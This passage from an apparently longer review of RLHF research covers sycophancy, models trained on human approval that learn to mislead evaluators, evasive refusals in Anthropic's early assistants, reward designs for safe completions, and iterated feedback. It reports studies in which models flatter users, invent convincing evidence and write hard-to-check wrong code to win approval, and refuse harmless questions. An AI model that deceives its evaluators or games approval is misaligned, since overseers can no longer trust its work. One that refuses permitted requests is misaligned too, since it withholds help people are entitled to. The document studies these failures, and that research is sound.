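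To test the effect of optimization, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 PM to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always prefers a truthful answer would still have selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because the sample contained nothing better. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the PM scored a false one higher.

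Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise a text because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the preference model from that training for best-of-n sampling from an ordinary helpful model, the responses were less likely to repeat such mistakes or to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

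Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up that last point with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, including one built from Perez and colleagues' questions. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

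This is good evidence against raters being the main cause of sycophancy in models like these. It applies less well to the 2022 study, whose policies were never trained to imitate curated answers. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models wrote much of the example data. Those models had already been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have entered the data through them. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity.

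### Approval without correctness

The most direct test of the warning about subtle errors is to train a policy on a reward modelled on human judgment, then check both what people think of its answers and whether the answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known solutions.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators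 then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
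| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less.

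Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the policy could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

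Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages, and switched to a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original policy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance. But unlike in the original setup, it did not decline as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for that decline. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problem descriptions.

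The original team defended the design in a reply published with the critique on LessWrong. They wrote that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model because real raters can't check a long article for every answer either.

People did approve more wrong answers after training, and that measurement still stands. But in the reading task, the truth mostly could not be determined, so the results there are poor evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when a model can earn reward by being right. They are better evidence about questions that neither the policy nor the judge can settle. The 2022 study included some questions of that kind, since its preference models scored answers like the one about "gaol" without any source to check them against.

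*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by about 4% each. The wording became more slippery as ratings rose, but these figures don't measure whether the evaluators came to believe anything false.

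## Evasive answers to sensitive questions

At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, if a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help. The researchers wrote that this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

The final model was still sometimes evasive. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologized and said that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it disclaimed any personal opinion, then said that US law allows it and that about 60% of Americans are in favour. It answered fully and without hedging when asked whether people with mental illness are "crazy". The researchers chose these questions to illustrate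 the range of responses, so the samples don't show how common evasion was.

### Why refusing scored so well

Bai and colleagues reasoned that a policy can probably get a very good score on a red-teaming prompt just by saying something like "I can't answer that." This requires the policy to recognize a harmful request, but not to write well or have any knowledge of the subject. Being helpful is much harder, so they expected a policy to learn to refuse before it learned to be helpful.

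Another experiment supports the claim that harmful requests are easy to recognize. The researchers recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and measured how far they were from the activations for ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best version of this method rated a random red-teaming prompt as stranger than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94% for the largest model, and even the 13-million-parameter model reached 86%.

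Anthropic's method of collecting comparisons further encouraged refusal. Red-teamers picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. By the third turn, the model had therefore already given two bad replies, and both new candidates continued from them. In helpfulness conversations, each turn instead built on the better answer. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

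Suppose workers compare burglary instructions with a curt refusal and pick the instructions as more harmful 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference model (PM) that fits these choices scores the refusal about 2.9 points above the instructions. A thoughtful reply that explains why burglary is wrong and asks why the user is considering it might deserve a higher score than the curt refusal. But if the data contain hardly any such replies, training doesn't determine their score. A policy trained against the PM gains the 2.9 points by giving the curt refusal and then has no clear incentive to switch to the thoughtful reply.

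Bai and colleagues wanted models to reply more thoughtfully instead of evading sensitive questions. They informally used the term "hostage negotiator" for a model that engages with the person, explains its objection and perhaps tries to talk them out of a harmful plan.

To see how far training had gone, the researchers plotted the preference model's scores for a 52-billion-parameter policy on held-out prompts, with separate plots for helpfulness and red-teaming prompts. They compared these with the preference model's scores for answers in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores were well within the range of the helpfulness data, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the red-teaming data, where the preference model had seen few examples. The researchers inferred that they had overoptimized the policy for harmlessness and probably underoptimized it for helpfulness.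 They expected the model to be very hard to provoke but not very useful.

The position on the upper tail is weaker evidence of overoptimization than it seems. The red-teaming data consist largely of poor answers, because workers tried to elicit them and then continued the conversation from the worst ones. So even a perfect hostage negotiator's answers would presumably score on the upper tail. The plot shows that the PM was scoring answers in a range where it had little data, but not whether those scores were wrong.

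### What happens when a preference model sees only one kind of comparison

Refusing is the best way to do well on red-teaming prompts and among the worst on helpfulness prompts, so a PM has to learn when each standard applies. Bai and colleagues tested how much this depends on the training mix by training PMs of all seven sizes on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all red-teaming comparisons in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences in the amount of data could not affect the result.

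A preference model trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-teaming data did far worse than chance on the other kind, so the preference it had learned led it to choose the response people had rejected more often than not. The model trained on helpfulness data presumably favours the response that does what the user asks, which is usually the harmful one when the prompt comes from red-teaming. Training only on red-teaming data makes the model favour the more cautious response.

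Mixed training largely solved this, and larger PMs were less sensitive to the proportions. Their average accuracy over the two test sets rose steeply once the mixture included some of each kind of comparison, then stayed fairly flat across the middle proportions. Small PMs had a more distinct peak and lost more accuracy on either side of it. Weighting red-teaming comparisons two or three times as heavily as helpfulness comparisons also gave a better average than equal weights, since the full data set contained more helpfulness comparisons.

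Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed PM may in effect classify the conversation first and then apply the matching standard. That would explain the therapy advice. A harmless complaint about a bad day may resemble the red-teaming conversations more than it resembles a request to edit a letter, and a PM that misclassifies it would reward a cautious non-answer. Larger PMs may handle the mixture better because they separate reasonable requests from harmful ones more reliably, though average accuracy on the two test sets is weak evidence of how they handle messages that fall between the two.

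### An overtrained policy or the wrong target

Calling the evasive policies overoptimized suggests that the reward was sound and training went too far. In that case, the workers preferred good replies and the preference model learned this correctly from the answers it saw, but the policy then began producing replies that the model scored unreliably. Stopping training earlier would then help, as would collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

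But the PM's ranking of curt refusals first may have been correct, given what the workers were asked to judge. If the only question is which answer does more harm, "I can't answer that" is almost impossible to beat, since a longer reply has more room to include something objectionable. More comparisons under the same instructions would only confirm the ranking, so the remedy is to ask workers a different question. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more harmlessness data to fill out the upper tail, but noted that if refusing counts as the least harmful behaviour, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

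A small experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Workers would see a curt refusal and a well-explained refusal of the same harmful request and, following the original instruction, pick the more harmful one. If they mostly pick the curt refusal while the PM scores it higher, the PM is mispredicting the workers' judgments. If they are split, or pick the well-explained refusal, the PM has learned the judgments that the instruction produces, and the instruction is at fault.

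The therapy advice needs a separate test, because a complaint about a bad day belongs in the helpfulness task. Workers on that task would probably prefer a sympathetic reply to a stock recommendation of professional help. If they did, and the PM scored the recommendation higher, that would be a robustness failure regardless of the red-teaming instructions.

### More helpfulness prompts

The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. As a hypothetical example, suppose that treating every sensitive message as an attack raises a policy's average score by 1 point on red-teaming prompts and lowers it by 0.5 points on helpfulness prompts. If half the prompts are red-teaming prompts, this behavior raises the overall average by 0.25 points. If only a fifth are, it lowers the average by 0.2 points, and training will discourage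 it.

This changes how often caution lowers the policy's reward, but not how the PM scores each response. A policy that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt avoids that loss entirely and has no incentive to stop giving curt refusals to real attacks. Bai and colleagues report that they could tune the balance to produce models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. Neither extreme is a "hostage negotiator" that engages with a harmful request and tries to dissuade the user.

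The researchers' proposal to have workers pick the best answer instead of the most harmful one would go further, but in early versions some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and made errors as a result. The last phase of data collection included no red-teaming, so the final PM still learned about harm almost entirely from the original comparisons.

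### What the preferred answers looked like

Anthropic released its comparison data, and outside researchers Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read a random 10% of the red-teaming conversations, about 4,200, and classified the answer that training treats as better.

Of the answers marked as harmless, the auditors judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful themselves and counted as better only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer properly. It wrote nonsense, repeated the question, said it didn't understand or asked for more information. The auditors classified each conversation only once, so these shares are uncertain. The result closely fits the account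 by Bai and colleagues, but they hadn't mentioned that a model could learn to look confused as well as to refuse. Even the acceptable group includes plain refusals, so very few examples show the assistant acting as a "hostage negotiator" by explaining why a request is harmful.

Some of the red-teaming prompts were harmless. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. Data like these could teach a preference model to reward non-answers to innocent questions.

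To see what models learn from the comparisons, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models, which had not had extensive safety training. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that superficially resemble them.

| Base model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
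|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The red-teaming data made the models refuse dangerous requests more often, but also many harmless ones. When the auditors substituted the names of 50 groups into the prompts about discrimination, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. OPT's fell less, and Pythia's rose slightly.

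These models each had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had found that small PMs handle mixed data worst. The audit also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count an apology for not understanding as a refusal. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a 52-billion-parameter assistant. But they show that the comparisons can produce evasiveness without PPO or a separate preference model, so excessive optimization of a PM can't be the only cause.

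Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the Anthropic study. Half mentioned its trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, generally as something that safety requires. Chehbouni's team objects that some of the trade-off comes from poor data. The two goals do conflict when a user wants help with a murder, but not when a harmless question names an ethnic group, so refusing to answer that question is an error.

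### Changing what counts as a good refusal

In December 2022, Anthropic addressed evasive answers in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train an assistant that declines harmful requests but always explains why. The method kept human comparisons for helpfulness and replaced all human judgments of harm with judgments by a language model.

A model trained only to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, then criticized each answer in light of a written principle and rewrote it. A new model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, which the researchers considered rarely evasive. This new model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model judged which was better according to one of 16 principles. One principle favoured what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The researchers trained the preference model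 for reinforcement learning on 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 183,000 of these judgments.

This approach supplied much of what the 2022 red-teaming data lacked, because both answers in a pair came from a model that already tended to engage with the user. The PM could therefore learn to tell a good reply from a mediocre one. The researchers describe the final policy as "virtually never evasive". Crowdworkers also rated it more harmless than a policy trained on the human comparisons, but the test favoured the final policy because workers had instructions to prefer the answer that explained itself when two were equally harmless.

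Those instructions make the paper useful evidence about the original failure. As a baseline, the researchers trained a new helpful-and-harmless policy on human comparisons from the earlier period. Under the new instructions, its harmlessness Elo score fell in the later stages of training, which they suspected was because it was becoming more evasive. Yet the same kind of policy became steadily less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, for which a language model predicted how successful a red-teamer would rate their own attempt.

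The policy seems to have kept getting better at what the old instructions asked for while getting worse at what Anthropic wanted. If the PM had just been wrong about harm, one would expect the policy to have become more harmful at some point. *Constitutional AI* gives the same explanation, attributing the evasive replies to crowdworkers who rewarded them. The evidence is imperfect, because the company had also switched to a different pool of workers and the absolute scale relied on another learned model. But for curt replies to real attacks, it favours the explanation that the PM had learned the wrong target.

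The sameness of the early replies looks more like overoptimization, and it recurred in the new system. When the researchers trained too long, the policy became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such policy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly" as they were. This is much like recommending therapy to everyone, even though the reward no longer favoured evasion. It seemed to help to reword the principles to discourage overreaction, to use many principles instead of one, and to limit the judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned in writing before judging.

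### Paying for safety and help together

A language model trained to refuse can also let harmful requests through if they sound innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, in which two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. Like Anthropic's early policies, o3 was mainly classifying the request. It fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

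OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. The following invented scores show how the product works for a dangerous request.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
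|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A curt refusal now receives almost no reward, so training can keep improving the policy after it has learned to recognize the danger. The last row shows a possible drawback. Because the two scores trade off, a detailed answer that breaks the rules slightly can score higher overall than a perfectly safe one.

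Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Among answers graded safe, the new reward raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and gave higher marks for safety education and alternatives. Safety was similar or better overall, but declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers thought the additional failures there were probably of low severity, as the last row of the table would suggest.

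Human reviewers' ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. So at least in these reviewers' judgment, a model can be more forthcoming about sensitive requests without becoming less safe.

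Some later work keeps refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) intervenes while a model is running and aims to make its refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which questions it will answer.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In these cases, people or a model had judged the answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report that a model can also stop answering when the reward does not depend on whether it answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words but not correctness. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The researchers call this strategic abstention.

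The design doesn't establish that the model learned to avoid committing itself. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the prompt required the answer on the last line, but the formula gave higher rewards for longer responses up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have run out of room before the answer, as Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether this was the cause, but they left that for later.

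They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward, but it depends on the assumption that models which answer will sometimes write less. Without that assumption, abstaining has no advantage, because the formula gives a long response the same score with or without an answer line, provided there is room for it. The experiment used one model, one training run and a handwritten formula, so it provides little evidence about learned preference models. It does illustrate the weaker point that if the reward gives no credit for an answer, training may remove it as a side effect of optimizing for something else. This point applies to the red-teaming data too.

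### Refusals in 2026

By 2026, developers were reporting low refusal rates for harmless requests alongside their safety results. In June, Anthropic reported very low rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's early policies had failed to improve on both at once. Each company used its own tests and prompts, so these results aren't comparable with XSTest results or with those of the 2022 models.

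The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness still appears in places. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tasks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Users may also get refusals that have little to do with the model's training, because Anthropic runs separate classifiers that can block a request to its strongest models or pass it to an older one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in one index of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A model with a very low refusal rate in its developer's tests can therefore still be almost unusable for a biologist.

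Anthropic chose a wide safety margin knowing that it would block harmless requests, so these blocks are not a sign that a learned reward has gone wrong. The company can also adjust a filter without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. For Fable 5.1, which was more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic again chose a wider margin and said that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses.

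## Collecting new feedback from each newly trained model

Bai and colleagues believed that their preference models became less reliable at high scores because the data contained too few comparisons between high-scoring answers. They proposed using each newly trained policy to generate such answers for crowdworkers to compare, a method they called iterated online RLHF.

### The weekly cycle

The procedure is short:

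1. Train the best policy possible against the current PM.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to that policy and compare its answers.
3. Add the new comparisons to all the old ones, and train new PMs on the whole collection.
4. Train new policies against the new PMs, and return to step 2.

Anthropic ran this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks, which produced the 22,000 comparisons in the online data set. Each time, the researchers trained new PMs, and new policies that started again from the initial assistant. They did not try continuously updating a single PM or policy as data arrived, which is what "online" usually means.

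Raters see an error more often as a policy exploits it more. In the earlier example, a flourish appears in one answer in a thousand and scores far higher than it should. Training a PM to recognize that people don't like the flourish requires pairs in which only one answer has it. Anthropic's 44,000 base comparisons for helpfulness would contain about 88 such pairs. Once a policy has learned to use the flourish in half its answers, 1,000 new comparisons would contain about 500.

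This stops working if the policy puts the flourish in every answer, because workers then never see an answer without it and the researchers can't learn from the new comparisons whether people like it. Bai and colleagues worried about this because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied. As a partial solution, they deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. A worker could then compare an early snapshot's answer, without the flourish, to a later snapshot's answer with it. The researchers could also tell from these comparisons which snapshots were better.

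High-scoring answers, which had been rare, became common in the new data, which is all the method requires. The final preference model gave the online answers higher scores, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because the policies had been trained to score well with closely related preference models.

### A test with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on the static data, but this was not a fair test of the online method. The online policies used about 20% more comparisons, their preference model was trained on contexts twice as long, and their reinforcement learning was more stable because it reused each sample more times.

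The researchers therefore trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings, both for helpfulness only. One used a preference model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons. The other used a preference model trained on about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data, roughly the same total. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on the mixture. Neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain this result.

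However, several other differences between the runs could have contributed. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF-trained policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, which also produces higher-scoring answers but uses no reinforcement learning. An additional run on equal parts of base and rejection-sampling data would have shown how much the online comparisons added.

Bai and colleagues also say that online training is harder to judge because their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and its quality probably improved. Two thirds of the mixture came from the later phases, so better judgment by the raters may account for some of the improvement seen with online training. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons, along with prompts written by a language model, so the second policy trained on later conversations as well as against a different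 PM.

The test also measured the quality of the policy, not the reliability of the PM. A policy can improve because its PM ranks good answers more accurately, even if the PM still overestimates the improvement. To find out whether the overestimate had shrunk, the researchers would have needed to compare predicted and actual Elo gains for both runs. They did compare them for the final online policies, and the PM still predicted a larger gain than crowdworkers reported after five weeks of fresh feedback.

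The test also does not show whether the method helps with evasive answers, because both policies were trained only for helpfulness and the online rounds included no red-teaming. The only relevant measurement was made during training of the final helpful-and-harmless policy, when the researchers checked how often it assigned a higher probability to the better answer in a held-out pair than to the worse one. This rate did not seem to improve on red-teaming pairs, which they attributed to the large share of helpfulness prompts in training.

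### What repeated rounds could add in theory

Gao and colleagues used their formula for a single run of reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of repeated feedback. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the early gain and β its erosion. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

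and k rounds together gain

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The first two terms are the gain from a single run, so the benefit of the extra rounds is βd ln k.

For five rounds, ln k is about 1.61. If α is 1, β is 0.4 and d is 10 (100 nats), a single run gains about 0.8 points of true reward, because it has gone well past its peak. Five rounds gain about 7.2, because each round covers a distance of only 2 and stops before overoptimization begins.

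The α term doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so new rounds don't reduce regressional Goodhart, the selection of noise along with quality. The calculation doesn't include errors in the labels themselves, and new rounds would repeat those errors.

The result assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so the fifth reward model is no better or worse than the first. It also assumes that distances add up, so five rounds that each cover a distance of 2 move the policy a distance of 10. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on how divergence grew in their single runs and left a test with several rounds to future work.

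They also warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. In the example, it gives a gain of 12.8 points with 20 rounds, but a policy with no overoptimization would gain only αd, or 10 points. The error comes from the single-run formula, which is too steep at very short distances.

Adding the distances from each round makes sense if each policy continues training from the previous one. Anthropic restarted each policy from the initial assistant, so each covered the whole distance in one run, trained against a preference model that had learned from answers produced further from that starting point. The calculation supports collecting fresh feedback in general, but it doesn't model Anthropic's procedure.

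### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the missing experiment on a small scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, as in the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, this larger model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated almost every variant with eight random seeds.

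Anyone who runs several rounds must decide what to carry over from one to the next, and Wolf and colleagues compared the options.

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest; the mean or lowest score from all rounds' models; one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
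| Where the policy starts | The initial policy; the latest policy; a blend of the two | The initial policy was most robust |

When the researchers pooled data and started fresh each time, the gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round, and the judge's scores at a given divergence rose. Anthropic's test did not measure this gap. For most variants, though, the improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four whichever options the researchers chose.

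Average scores can hide disagreement about the best answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the judge's. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. They diverged fastest in the first round. New feedback made the reward model reliable over a wider range, but the policy could still move outside it.

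The choice of comparisons mattered most between about 50 and 200 nats, where pooling had a clear advantage. Beyond 200 nats, the judge's score for the first-round policy fell below zero, while its scores for the fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three data strategies. Two of those strategies used no more comparisons than the first round did. Like the equal-sized test at Anthropic, this suggests that the source of the answers matters as well as their number.

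Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many comparisons as the first, so its advantage comes at least partly from having more data. Each round here supplied only 1,000 comparisons, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from overcoming a data shortage that Anthropic didn't have, since it had 44,000 base comparisons for helpfulness alone.

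At the smaller size, combining reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean or lowest of their scores worked much better and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. However, running several reward models at once takes more memory and time, while pooling only lengthens the reward model's training.

When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy that started afresh improved every round, even though comparisons were sampled the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the trained policy's answers. If nearly all its answers are alike, PPO has few better ones to reinforce, and a corrected reward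 model can't help much.

The blend started each new round from parameters between the previous round's starting and trained parameters. It improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. The researchers think it might catch up with a fresh start after more rounds, because starting over limits how far any policy can improve. Over four rounds, their results favour Anthropic's choices to pool the data and start again, and count against the kind of continued training that Gao and colleagues' calculation seems to assume.

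The cycle may never settle on a stable reward model, which Wolf and colleagues describe as one that doesn't change when it is retrained on the answers of a policy optimized against it. A theorem from work on predictions that influence their own outcomes guarantees steady convergence to such a point under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers it next trains on. PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition, since a slight change in scores can lead to a very different policy. Even a stable reward model would share any mistakes its raters kept making.

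### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can also fail to correct an error even if the labels are right. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a policy's answers determine what its reward model will learn from next. Ordinary training leaves out this effect by treating the reward model as fixed. In their analysis, the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors and produce training data that reinforces them.

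This is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. Suppose answers improve up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. No amount of correct feedback will teach it to prefer 200 words. If it is trained on short answers, it learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer and longer answers. Training it on those very long answers then teaches it to reward brevity.

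Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction that shifts each answer's reward in the direction the next retraining would move its score. The exact correction requires knowing each answer's true quality. A less demanding approximation uses the change in scores between the last two versions of the reward model. Both rely on the labels, so an answer that raters overrate could receive a bonus.

In a toy problem with a known best answer, an ordinary policy first approached that answer and then drifted away over 4,000 rounds, while a corrected policy reached it. Giving the reward model more capacity also substantially improved ordinary training. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using a reward model in which only the final scoring layer could change. Another language model compared the policies' answers on 817 TruthfulQA questions. Excluding ties, it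 chose the corrected policy's answers 63% of the time when the correction used the simulated rater's true preferences, and 55% when it used an estimate of them.

These results compare two ways of running repeated rounds, so they don't show that ordinary rounds are worse than keeping the first reward model. Anthropic retrained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on all the data it had collected, so a lack of capacity was probably a smaller problem in its study. The risk is greater for a developer who saves money by retraining only a small part of the reward model.

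New labels are expensive, and Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid collecting them by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those that better represent what the current policy writes. Their method did significantly better than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot data. But reweighting can't add kinds of answers that the old data lack. At a divergence of 50 nats, a policy's typical answers are so improbable under the initial policy that the original comparisons would contain almost nothing like them, so the method presumably works best at modest divergences.

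### Adoption at Meta

By 2023, Meta was collecting comparisons in weekly batches. *Llama 2* reports that reward model accuracy can quickly degrade on answers from a newer model, so the team gathered comparisons using the latest version before each new round of tuning.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and much longer series. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It retrained its reward models on each new batch of comparisons together with the old ones, and started each version's training again from Llama 3.1. Meta aimed to increase user engagement, which Bai and colleagues had mentioned as a worrying commercial use of RLHF. Engagement has the advantage that a company can measure it directly, by giving different versions to randomly chosen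 users.

The report measures how quickly reward models go out of date, which is rarely done. Each row of the table is a reward model trained on all batches up to its date in 2024, and each column shows the models' accuracy on one batch. For the comparisons in these batches, annotators judged the final response in an existing conversation.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
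|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
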